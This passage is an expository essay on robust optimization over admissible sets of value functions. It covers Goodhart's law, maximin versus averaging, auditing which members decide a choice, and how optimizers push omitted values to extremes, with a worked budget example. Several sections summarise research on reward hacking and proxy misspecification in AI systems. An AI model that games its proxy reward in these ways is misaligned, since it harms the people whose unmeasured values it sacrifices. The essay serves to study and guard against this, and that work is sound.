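# When a set of admissible values is wrong: robust optimization, its boundaries and values outside the set

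## Sets of admissible values and the two ways they go wrong

Robust optimization is the study of how to choose well when part of the problem is uncertain. A designer lists every description of the problem that might be right and looks for a choice that does acceptably under all of them. The uncertain part is usually a fact, such as next year's demand or the strength of a beam, but it can also be the objective. A designer who does not know exactly what is worth pursuing can give an optimizer (any process that searches for high-scoring options, from a planning office to an AI system) a collection of value functions and tell it to do well under all of them. That collection is the admissible value set, and each function in it is a member.

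How much protection this gives depends on which values are in the set. A set is misspecified if it leaves out the values people hold, or if it contains values that nobody has reason to take seriously but that still determine the choice.

### Value functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

A value function takes a description of an outcome and returns a number, higher for better outcomes. Economists call it a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is usually called a reward function, and the rewards typically add up over time. A proxy is a value function used in place of another, usually because the other is too hard to measure or write down. A school authority that cares about education but ranks schools by test scores is using a proxy.

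The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". People have since used "Goodhart's law" much more broadly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) clarifies the term using two functions on the same states of the world, a goal G and a proxy M. A regulator who cannot act on G directly picks a threshold and allows only states whose M exceeds it. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between M and G can then break, three of which are regressional (selecting on the proxy also selects for noise), causal (intervening on the proxy can bypass the goal) and adversarial (other agents can exploit the regulator's reliance on the proxy).

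The remaining one is extremal Goodhart, in which selection on the proxy pushes the world into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line to a curve whose bend is too slight to notice in the observed range but becomes large further out. Or the relationship may be correct where people observed it and different elsewhere, as the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The second is worse for a designer, because even a perfect fit to ordinary conditions does not reveal the change.

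Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a world whose value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best attainable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimizer maximizes x alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This is a serious loss for a world that started at x = y = 3, worth 6, but a small gain for one that started at x = y = 2, worth 4. Leaving a good feature out of the proxy therefore does harm when the world had enough of that feature to lose.

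Further optimization can also become pointless without being harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates the cases by how often the discrepancy between proxy and goal is extreme. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, raising the proxy remains useful. As large discrepancies become more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring candidates shrinks to zero, and more optimization achieves nothing. Beyond that point the correlation turns negative, and more optimization lowers the expected value of the goal.

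### From one function to a set

If the trouble comes from optimizing a single wrong function, an obvious response is to treat the right function as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass, and who never thinks about lava. The maps she had in mind contained no lava, so any weight on it would have produced the same behaviour, and her function is no evidence of how she feels about it. The robot should treat her function as an observation about what she wants and work out which reward functions could have led her to write it. In the experiments, the robot sampled several of these and chose the path with the best worst-case reward across them. On test maps that were 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions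 of the task, where it had a direct indicator for each terrain.

Economists have used sets to represent uncertainty about probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe John, a 70-year-old smoker who enters the same medical data into five online calculators and gets ten-year risks of heart disease between 25% and 53%. If he picked one figure, or averaged them with weights he made up, he would be basing an important decision on an arbitrary number. They argue that it is more rational for him to admit that he does not know the probability. Their decision rules use a set of probabilities and one fixed utility function. Three rules carry over to a set of value functions, where the values vary instead.

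Maximin takes each option's lowest value under any member of the set and picks the option for which this value is highest. It can be used without judging which members are more likely to be right.

Averaging gives every member a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as optimizing one function, the weighted mean of the members, so the designer's uncertainty drops out of the decision.

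Unanimity ranks one option above another only if the first does at least as well under every member of the set and better under at least one. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so the designer has to add a default, such as keeping the status quo until a unanimously better option turns up.

Moving from probabilities to values loses a common scale. John's probabilities all feed into one utility function, which supplies that scale, but value functions come without one, and maximin compares numbers across them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can change which action maximin picks. Suppose every reward function is shifted so that the second of two actions scores zero. Unless the first action is better under every function, its worst score is now negative and maximin picks the second. If the first action is set to zero instead, the choice can flip, even though each function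 still ranks the two actions as before. These shifts don't affect a choice made by averaging. Anyone who uses maximin over values therefore has to make a substantive decision about which baseline means the same thing under every function.

Recent work mostly builds the set around a best guess. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an estimated utility function and admits every function whose parameters lie within a chosen distance of it, because the utility that counts at deployment may differ from the one used in training. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, admit every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations visited by a reference policy, which is a known, trusted way of behaving. Both papers then apply maximin.

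A budget problem is about the smallest case with all the necessary parts. There is a budget B, which the optimizer can spend on good a, spend on good b, or leave unspent as c, so that a + b + c = B and none of the three is negative. The admissible value set contains

u1 = 1.5a + 0.5b

u2 = 0.5a + 1.5b

and all mixtures of the two. A mixture with share t of u1 gives a the weight 0.5 + t and b the weight 1.5 − t, for any t from 0 to 1. The designer is thus sure that both goods are worth having and that their weights add up to 2, and is unsure only about the split. Every member scores an unspent budget at zero, which settles the baseline. Every member also gives c no weight at all.

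### What the set should contain

Calling a set wrong requires a standard to judge it against. Most of the literature uses "true reward" or "true utility" for this, and it is not clear that those terms always refer to anything. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, let alone be able to write them out in detail. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) raises a more technical difficulty. A person chooses a reward function using their own picture of the task and of what the robot can do. Within that picture, the function produces exactly the behaviour they want, so to them it is the true one. In the robot's actual surroundings it may produce something else, and sometimes no single reward function meets the person's expectations both in their picture and in those surroundings.

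The term endorsed values avoids some of this. It means the values people hold or would accept on reflection, and outcomes are judged good or bad by those values. Endorsed values can be vague and need not amount to one precise function. Neth shows that one workable condition for proxy failure requires only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and that a weaker one requires only that some outcomes be best. The term leaves open whose reflection counts and how long they get to reflect, and no choice of words will settle those disputes. Below, endorsed values are often written as a single function for convenience.

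### A missing value and an implausible member

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses under consideration. For a set of admissible values, this means that the endorsed values are in the set.

The idea comes from learning theory, where it is clearer what goes wrong without it. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses all miss the truth still has one guarantee, according to Demski and Garrabrant: its predictions will be worse than those of any hypothesis on its list by at most a fixed amount that depends on how much it initially trusted that hypothesis. But its beliefs can oscillate forever, and its estimates of simple averages can be arbitrarily bad. For AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, the existing results about good actions, as opposed to good predictions, all assume realizability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents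 Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that this assumption cannot be expected to hold in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, the underlying theory, replaces single probability distributions with credal sets (closed convex sets of distributions) and values an action by its worst case. With values, the doubt arises more simply, because people forget things, as Alice forgot lava.

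*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of a set that omits the correct value. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm down because they want cups kept close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table, so it interprets the push as evidence about something else. Keeping a full probability distribution over the objectives does not help here, because the distribution assigns no probability to all of them being wrong.

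The budget problem has the same gap if people want to keep a reserve for emergencies, because their endorsed values give weight to c and no mixture of u1 and u2 does. Adding a thousand more ways of dividing the weight between a and b would make the set look more thorough without closing the gap. Neth makes this point about sets of proxies in general, arguing that doing well on all of them can still miss features nobody is able to measure. The formal guarantees are limited in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much their policy improves on the reference policy, but the bound is guaranteed only if the true reward lies in the set.

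Including an implausible member causes a different kind of failure. When the designer averages, an implausible member with a small weight has a small effect. Maximin has no weights, so one member can determine the choice. Suppose someone adds to the budget problem the function u3 = −a − b, under which every unit of spending is a harm. Any spending now has a negative worst case, while spending nothing scores zero under every member, so maximin leaves the whole budget unspent. This happens however many other members score spending above zero, and even if nobody can justify including u3.

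Even a careful designer can define the set in a way that admits members like u3. The correlation condition that Liu and colleagues use constrains a reward function only in situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the set admits functions with arbitrarily terrible rewards, so a policy that goes there has no lower bound on its worst case. A cautious designer may want this, but it rules out unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their lava-avoiding robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". Whether such a member is a mistake depends on whether anyone has a reason to believe it, a kind of judgement that the designer seemed able to avoid by using maximin.

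Fixing one fault tends to cause the other. Enlarging the set to include values that were left out can also let in one like u3, while removing odd-looking members may remove endorsed values too. In Liu and colleagues' method, the assumed correlation r controls this trade-off. A low r makes the method more cautious, and a high r makes it rely more on the proxy. But no setting of such a parameter guarantees that the set is right. The budget set with u3 added is wrong in both ways, since it contains a member nobody believes and still has none that assigns value to a reserve for its own sake.

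### Two boundaries

"Boundary" here can mean the edge of the set of value functions or the edge of the set of attainable outcomes, and the two are easily confused. In the budget problem, the set of value functions is a line segment from u1 to u2, and a function such as 1.8a + 0.2b lies just past one end. The attainable outcomes are the possible ways to divide B, and they form a triangle. An outcome is on the triangle's edge when a, b or c is zero, and at a corner when all the money goes to one place.

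Extremal Goodhart is a problem with the outcomes an optimizer reaches. A strong optimizer goes to the edge of what it can attain, as it did when it drove beauty to zero, and it may do so even when its value function is in the middle of the admissible set. A missing value is a fault in the set itself, even if the optimizer is too weak to reach anything extreme. The two problems are worse together, because an optimizer loses the least measured value by giving up something to which no function in the set gives weight.

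The two problems have different remedies. Widening the set of value functions does not restrict which outcomes the optimizer can reach. Forbidding extreme outcomes limits the damage a bad set can do but does not improve the set. The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires both that the true reward satisfy the correlation condition and that the new policy stay within situations the reference policy sometimes visits.

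## Finding which members of the set decide the choice

Maximin judges each option by the lowest score that any member of the admissible value set gives it, and some member at the edge of the set always gives that score. A few of these members determine which option it chooses from the edge of the attainable outcomes. A designer who can identify them knows where a mistake in the set would do damage. The budget problem with B = 10 is small enough to work through by hand.

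### Why mixtures never matter

For a fixed option, the score changes linearly as the member moves from u2 to u1. Spending 6 on a and 4 on b scores 9 under u2 and 11 under u1, so a mixture with share t of u1 gives a score of 9 + 2t, which is lowest at u2, where t = 0. For any option, the slope is the amount spent on a minus the amount spent on b. The worst case is therefore u2 when more is spent on a and u1 when more is spent on b. When the amounts are equal, every mixture gives the same score.

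The same thing happens in any set, because an average of several numbers is never below the smallest. An extreme point is a point of a convex set that is not a mixture of other points in it. If the set is convex and compact (it includes its edge and does not extend to infinity), an option's score is linear in the weights on members, and its minimum occurs at an extreme point.

*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) proves that a plan satisfies a constraint for every possible value of the uncertain coefficients in a convex set if it does so at the set's extreme points. Any coefficients in the set are a weighted average of extreme points, so taking the same weighted average of the inequalities at those points shows that the constraint holds for those coefficients too. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the corresponding rule that replacing the uncertainty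 set with its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it, leaves the robust problem unchanged.

So adding compromises between existing members gives a designer no extra protection. Likewise, someone who starts with a whole polygon of members can discard all but the corners. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) gives an example with three states of the world and five acts. Its credal set requires that the third state be no likelier than the first and have probability at most 0.3, which makes a polygon with four corners. Checking those corners is enough to find each act's lowest expected utility. The act that yields 5, 4 and 3 in the three states has a lowest expected utility of 4, compared with 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the other four. Maximin therefore picks it, although it is not the best act in any single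 state.

When a designer describes the members of the set by a parameter, checking only the extreme points of the parameter's range can miss the worst case. *A biobjective approach to robustness based on location planning* (2016) allows this shortcut if costs are convex in the parameter, so values must be concave. Suppose people find one room temperature unbearable, somewhere between 18 and 24 degrees, and value a setting by its distance from that temperature. A setting of 21 scores 3 at both ends of the range, but its worst case is an unbearable temperature of 21, where it scores zero. Checking the extreme points is still enough for mixtures of their value functions, but the function for 21 degrees is not a mixture of the functions for 18 and 24.

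### Solving the budget problem

Moving a unit of money from c to a adds 1.5 to the score under u1 and 0.5 under u2. Any option that leaves money unspent can therefore be improved under both members, so the maximin choice has c = 0. Then b = 10 − a, and the score is 5 + a under u1 and 15 − a under u2. The lower score rises until a reaches 5 and falls afterwards.

| Spending on a, b and c | Score under u1 | Score under u2 | Worst case |
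|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimizer hedges between a and b because the members weight them differently. Both members score higher when money leaves c, so the optimizer takes all the money out of c, reaching that edge of the attainable outcomes, as it would with either member alone. The reserve would also end up empty if every member gave c a weight of 0.2. Maximin hedges only against differences between members. Where they all agree, or all leave something out, it optimizes as aggressively as an ordinary optimizer.

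### The least favourable mixture

Another way to solve the problem is to find the least favourable mixture, which is the weighted average of members whose best attainable score is lowest. If u1 has share t, the weights on the two goods are 0.5 + t and 1.5 − t. The best plan spends all the money on the good with the larger weight, and its score is 10 times that weight. This score is 15 at t = 0 and t = 1, and falls to its lowest value, 10, at t = 1/2. The least favourable mixture is therefore a + b.

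Both calculations arrive at 10. One half of this is true in every problem: no option can guarantee more than the best attainable score under a mixture, whichever mixture one picks, because an option's worst score is never above its average score. The other half is the minimax theorem. John von Neumann proved it for two players who each choose probabilities over finitely many moves. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a much more general version, from which the form needed here follows. If the options form a convex, compact set, and every member is continuous and concave (an option halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores), then

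max over options of the min over mixtures = min over mixtures of the max over options.

The weights on a finite list of members form a convex, compact set, and the score is linear in them, so a designer only has to check the conditions on the options and the members.

Convexity of the options matters in practice. Suppose the budget is indivisible and must go to a, to b, or nowhere. The best guarantee is then 5, while the lowest best-attainable score over mixtures of the members is still 10. A coin toss between a and b has an expected score of 10 under both members, so it closes the gap if the designer is willing to judge lotteries by their expected score. Continuity matters too. Sion gives an example on two unit intervals that meets the theorem's convexity requirements, but jumps in the payoff leave one side of the equation at 0 and the other at 1.

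When the two sides are equal, the maximin choice is also a best option under the least favourable mixture. Call the common value v, the maximin choice x and the least favourable mixture m. Since x scores at least v under every member, it scores at least v under m. No option scores more than v under m, so x scores exactly v. This score is a weighted average of x's scores under the members, which are all at least v. The average can equal v only if x scores exactly v under every member with positive weight, so m puts weight only on binding members.

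The converse is false, because optimizing the least favourable mixture in place of the set gives the right value but can still lead to a bad choice. In the budget problem, every way of spending the full 10 maximizes a + b, including putting everything on a, which scores 5 under u2.

Statisticians know the same result as a link between worst-case and Bayesian methods. They usually minimize losses, and their uncertainty is about the prior, a probability distribution over the unknown facts. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains that the worst-case rule is the Bayes rule when the set of admissible priors contains only one, and guards against the worst possible fact, however unlikely, when the set contains all priors. Between these limits, the worst-case rule is the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior if the minimax and maximin expected losses are equal.

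One could therefore read the weights as beliefs. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives the most appealing version of that reading. It measures the uncertainty in a distribution by the lowest expected loss a decision maker can achieve under it. The least favourable distribution is then the most uncertain one in the family. With a particular loss function, it is the distribution of maximum entropy, which many people use as a neutral summary of what they know. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether this justifies either method, and they warn that all minimax approaches have problems.

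When the set contains values, the budget problem gives a good reason not to read the weights as beliefs. If good b doubles in price, so that a + 2b + c = 10, the maximin choice becomes a = b = 3.33, with a score of 6.67 under both members. The least favourable mixture moves from equal shares to one sixth u1 and five sixths u2. The weights moved because the set of attainable outcomes changed, not because anyone learned more about what people value. Changing the units of a score also moves the weights. At the original prices, doubling every score under u1 lowers its weight from 1/2 to 1/3 and reduces spending on a from 5 to 1.67, even though u1 ranks every pair of options as before.

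### How many members it takes

Suppose the set is a list of a thousand members and each option has n adjustable quantities. In the budget problem n is 2, because c is whatever remains after a and b. If the members are concave and the options form a convex set, some n + 1 of the members are enough to determine the maximin value.

The proof uses Helly's theorem, by which a finite family of convex sets in n dimensions has a common point if every n + 1 of them do. Let v be the maximin value, and for each member collect the options that score strictly above v under it. Each collection is convex because the member is concave. No option belongs to all the collections, since it would then guarantee more than v. By Helly's theorem, some n + 1 of the collections therefore have no option in common, so the corresponding members alone limit the guaranteed value to v.

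*The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) makes the same argument for linear programs, where d constraints suffice in d variables. Maximin fits that form if we add the guaranteed value v as a variable and maximize it, subject to v being no higher than the score under each member. The "+ 1" comes from this added variable.

The number of members that decide the choice is often far below the limit. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) cites a study of electricity dispatch with 864 decision variables in which only three to five of the sampled scenarios determined the solution. A long list of members can therefore look like wide coverage even when the choice depends on only a few of them.

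Members of the set can fix the value without fixing the choice. The single function a + b caps the value at 10 but leaves every split of the money open. The result also depends on convexity. Suppose there are ten possible sites for a waste plant along a road, and ten members, each of which gives 0 to a different site and 1 to all the others. The only adjustable quantity is the position along the road, but all ten members are necessary. With all of them in the set, every site has a worst case of 0. If any one is removed, the site to which it gave 0 has a worst case of 1. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) constructs a continuous problem with the same property, where the number of deciding constraints equals the number of samples and so has no fixed limit.

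### Auditing the binding members

Geng and colleagues study electricity scheduling, where a plan has to remain feasible under many sampled scenarios of wind and demand. They define a support scenario as one whose removal changes the solution, and give a procedure for finding all of them. The same procedure can be used to audit an admissible value set by finding the members whose removal changes the choice.

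The auditor should first reduce the set to its extreme points, because the audit can fail otherwise. Suppose the list contains u1, u2 and their midpoint a + b. Removing any one of the three leaves the value at 10, so an auditor who checks only the value would conclude that no member matters. But removing u1 does change the choice, because every plan that spends everything and puts at most 5 on a is then optimal. It is therefore worth recording the new choice as well as the new value after each removal.

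The next step is to solve the problem and list the binding members, those whose score at the chosen option equals the worst case. In a convex problem, removing a member that scores the option strictly higher than the worst case doesn't change the optimal value. Some binding members can also be removed without changing it. Geng and colleagues show a case in which two scenarios are exactly at their limits but only one determines the solution.

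The implied weights narrow the list. Most optimization software reports a multiplier, or shadow price, for each constraint. In the maximin program these multipliers add up to 1 and are the weights of a least favourable mixture. They also measure how sensitive the guaranteed value is to each member's scores. In the budget problem u1 has weight 1/2, so raising its score by a small amount at every option raises the guaranteed value by half that amount. A designer who doubts the baseline of u1 can therefore see how much correcting it would change the guaranteed value. If the baseline should be one unit higher, the value rises from 10 to 10.5 and half a unit of money moves from a to b.

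A positive weight doesn't prove that a member matters, because the weights may not be unique. In a two-scenario example from Geng and colleagues, one commercial solver gave both scenarios positive weight, while another gave all the weight to the one that decides the choice. They prove that, outside degenerate cases, a support scenario has positive weight in every valid set of weights, so the auditor can skip members with zero weight. The auditor has to test each remaining member by removing it, solving the problem again, and putting it back before removing the next.

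The table gives the results for the original budget set and for the set with u3 = −a − b added.

| Set | Member removed | New choice of a, b and c | New worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, u2 | none | 5, 5, 0 | 10 |
| u1, u2 | u1 | 0, 10, 0 | 15 |
| u1, u2 | u2 | 10, 0, 0 | 15 |
| u1, u2, u3 | none | 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| u1, u2, u3 | u1 | 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| u1, u2, u3 | u2 | 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| u1, u2, u3 | u3 | 5, 5, 0 | 10 |

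In the original set, both members decide the choice. In the larger set, all three members are binding because an unspent budget scores zero under all three. The weights are also ambiguous, because we could validly put all the weight on u3, or half on u3 and a quarter on each of the others. We can tell that u3 alone is responsible only by removing members, so u3 is the member to argue about. Removing a member can never lower the worst case, so a rise after a removal is not evidence that the member was wrong.

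One-at-a-time removal can miss members that duplicate each other's effect. If u4 = −2a − 2b is added to the larger set, removing either u3 or u4 alone changes nothing, because the other still keeps the budget unspent. Geng and colleagues call a problem degenerate when the scenarios found by single removals do not reproduce the original value on their own. The auditor can test for this by solving again with only the members found so far. If the value is higher than before, something is missing. The auditor can then start from the full list and go through it one member at a time, permanently discarding each member whose removal leaves the value unchanged. The resulting list cannot shrink further, although a different order of removal may produce a different list. In Geng and colleagues' application, the daily decision about which power stations to run, 192 of 200 instances passed the test.

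Removing a single extreme point has no effect if the set has a round edge. A set of all weights within a given distance of a best guess, for example, has infinitely many extreme points, each with neighbours almost identical to it. The auditor instead has to cut away a patch of the edge around the binding member, or pull the edge in on that side, before solving again.

You can also check the proposed choice and weights without trusting the solver, by computing the choice's worst score and the best score any choice can attain under the weighted average. The maximin value lies between the two. For a = b = 5 with equal weights, both are 10, which proves that the choice is optimal.

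### The same set under averaging

Almost all of these questions have different answers under averaging. If u1 has weight p and u2 has the rest, averaging puts the whole budget into a at p = 0.51 and into b at p = 0.49. At exactly one half, every way of spending the full budget gives the same average score. At p = 0.51, moving from the even split to all a raises the average score from 10 to 10.1 and lowers the score under u2 from 10 to 5.

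Gilboa and Marinacci describe this difference in terms of hedging. In the maximin model for probabilities, the set contains a single distribution exactly when a half-and-half mixture of two equally good options is never better than either. In the budget problem, maximin ranks "all on a" and "all on b" equally, because each has a worst case of 5, and ranks the even split well above both. An equally weighted average gives all three options a value of 10.

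Under averaging, every member with positive weight contributes, including those in the middle of the set, so adding a mixture of existing members can change the choice. Suppose a designer weights all listed members equally and adds a third function that is nine parts u1 to one part u2. The average then favours a, which receives the whole budget, while the maximin choice stays at 5 and 5. Anyone auditing an averaged objective therefore has to check where the weights came from and how many near-copies of each view are on the list.

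A continuous path connects the two rules. *On the Relation between Robust and Bayesian Decision Making* shows that, for a class of robust problems, a sequence of Bayesian problems has solutions that approach the robust one, and that in the limit the decision maker is infinitely risk-averse and the exact prior weights stop mattering. The budget problem has a version of this. Instead of averaging the scores u, average −e^(−ku), which penalizes low scores more heavily as k grows. The best plan then spends

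a = 5 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2k)

on the first good, or the nearest amount between 0 and 10, and the rest on b. With p = 0.9, the plan puts everything on a at k = 0.1, 6.1 at k = 1 and 5.11 at k = 10. At k = 10, a designer who gives u1 a weight of only one in a thousand still spends 4.65 of the 10 on a.

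## Finding what the optimizer sacrifices outside the set

An audit of the binding members can only test values that are already in the set. For the original budget set, the audit would give the same result even if spending the money also poisoned a river that no member includes. The value of the maximin choice to people then depends on how far the values they endorse lie from the set.

### A guarantee and its limit

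Let x be the maximin choice, v its worst score under any member, and w a function that represents the endorsed values. Suppose some mixture q of the members stays within e of w on every attainable option. Then

w(x) ≥ q(x) − e ≥ v − e.

The first step applies the error bound at x. The second holds because a mixture's score for x is never below the lowest score that any of its members gives x. The outcome is therefore worth at least the maximin value minus e. If the endorsed values are a mixture of members, e is zero and people get at least v.

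This doesn't make x nearly the best option. The best attainable endorsed value is at most the best attainable value of q plus e, so the shortfall from it can be as large as

(best attainable q) − v + 2e.

If people's endorsed values are exactly u1 and the budget is 10, then e is zero, but the even split is worth 10 to them when they could have had 15. The first two terms cancel and leave a shortfall of at most 2e only if q is the least favourable mixture and the minimax equation holds.

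The proof uses the error only at x, but nobody knows x until the optimizer has finished searching, so the designer has to require closeness on every attainable option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that closeness on almost all of them is not enough. It considers a test that an agent's value function passes if, on randomly sampled states, it rarely differs from the human one by more than a small tolerance. The paper proves that for any continuous human value function on a bounded world, however strict the test, some function passes and yet drives human value to its minimum when an agent optimizes it hard enough. It constructs such a function by adding a thin spike to the human one at the worst state.

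Cross and colleagues' simplest example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash, even though it is wrong about only one setting. With more switches, a single wrong setting becomes a vanishing fraction of the total. They concede that they prove only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and that the spiked function is not a natural one.

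A set helps against spikes. If w(x) is d below v, every member scores x at least d too high, since each gives it a score of v or more. A spike in one member can't cause this if another member scores the same option low.

### A growing budget

Now suppose that the endorsed value in the budget problem is

w = (a + b) − 0.05(a + b)²,

where the square is a side effect of spending, such as pollution, that no member mentions. The closest mixture is a + b. It differs from w by 0.05(a + b)², which is largest when the whole budget B is spent, so e = 0.05B². The maximin choice still divides the whole budget equally between a and b, with a certified worst case of B.

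| Budget | Certified worst case | Error e | Endorsed value of the maximin choice | Best attainable endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | −40 | 5 |

Doubling the budget doubles the certified value and quadruples the error. The bound is exact here, since the endorsed value equals the certified value minus e in every row. Endorsed value peaks at a total of 10, where the next unit of spending would do as much harm as good, and any total above 20 is worse than spending nothing. With a budget of 10, the optimizer gets the best possible result only because its budget ends at that peak. With a budget of 40, it should spend 10 and leave 30 unspent, but it spends everything because that has a worst case of 40, compared with 10 for stopping at 10.

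All four rows use the same set, but the range of options over which it has to be accurate changes. The same set can therefore be good enough for a weak optimizer and worse than useless for a strong one. Giving an optimizer more reach improves the guarantee v − e only while v grows faster than e. The designer can calculate v from the set's members, but has to know what the set leaves out to calculate e.

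Experience at a small scale is a poor guide to the best stopping point. At a total of 1, the endorsed value is 0.95. If the side effect were half as strong, the endorsed value would be 0.975, a difference few people could detect, but the best stopping point would be 20 instead of 10. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate this turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, because without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, a harmless gap looks the same as one that becomes disastrous under strong optimization.

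Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result with the same shape. In their model a designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment, and a penalty limits how far the agent may depart from the best behaviour available to someone who knows nothing. However few bits of information about the true reward the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit, and some intermediate level of optimization pressure, that together beat the uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. For an unrestricted agent to stay above a safety threshold T, by contrast, the proxy must carry at least

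(1/p) × KL(T, r)

bits about the true reward. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, r is roughly the true reward to expect from optimizing an objective chosen blindly, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between two biased coins that land heads with chances T and r.

With T = 0.5, r = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with far worse cases, such as a coding agent for which describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome carries no information about the reward of another. They relax this to clusters of similar outcomes, but real values have much more structure. When outcomes are certain, the worst score across a fixed set of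 value functions is itself a fixed reward function, so the bound applies to maximin as well.

### Variables the objective leaves out

The side effect in the budget example is an example of a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in a discussion on the website Edge, which Neth quotes. A system that optimizes a function of many variables when the objective depends on only some of them "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very bad if people care about one of those variables. The qualifier "often" is needed because an ignored variable stays where it was if it has nothing to do with the objective. The optimizer pushes it to an extreme if moving it releases something the objective can use, as emptying the reserve released money for a and b.

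Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this into a theorem. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum value and uses some of a limited resource. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and omits the others, and it moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Their first theorem is that if the robot settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

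The same argument works for a finite set whose members all leave out the same attribute. Lowering that attribute frees resources, which the optimizer can spread over every attribute that any member includes. This raises every member's score, so the lowest score rises too. Maximin therefore drives the omitted attribute to its minimum, just as optimizing a single proxy does.

This need not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition under which omission can do arbitrarily great harm. For any proxy that leaves something out, and any utility level however low, utility ends up at or below that level once the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true if and only if, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level form a compact set, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes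 it either infeasible or undesirable.

The budget example has this form if the two attributes are total spending s and cleanliness d, where d is at most −0.05s² and the endorsed value is s + d. The budget B sets the floor on cleanliness, which is −5 for B = 10 and −80 for B = 40.

Diminishing returns are enough to make a problem compact in this sense, given two technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per additional unit of resource put into it. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually falls to zero, the optimizer keeps adding units that are worth less and less while giving up units of other attributes that are worth at least as much as before.

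They illustrate this with a recommender system that has four sources of value: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair in the proxy. If none of the four could go below zero, a system that started with 5 of each would fall from a total of 20 to about 14.1.

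Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some repairs work within the model. If the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, each gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. If people can also keep replacing the proxy, each time with one that contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity while the rest stay fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

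### When leaving something out does harm

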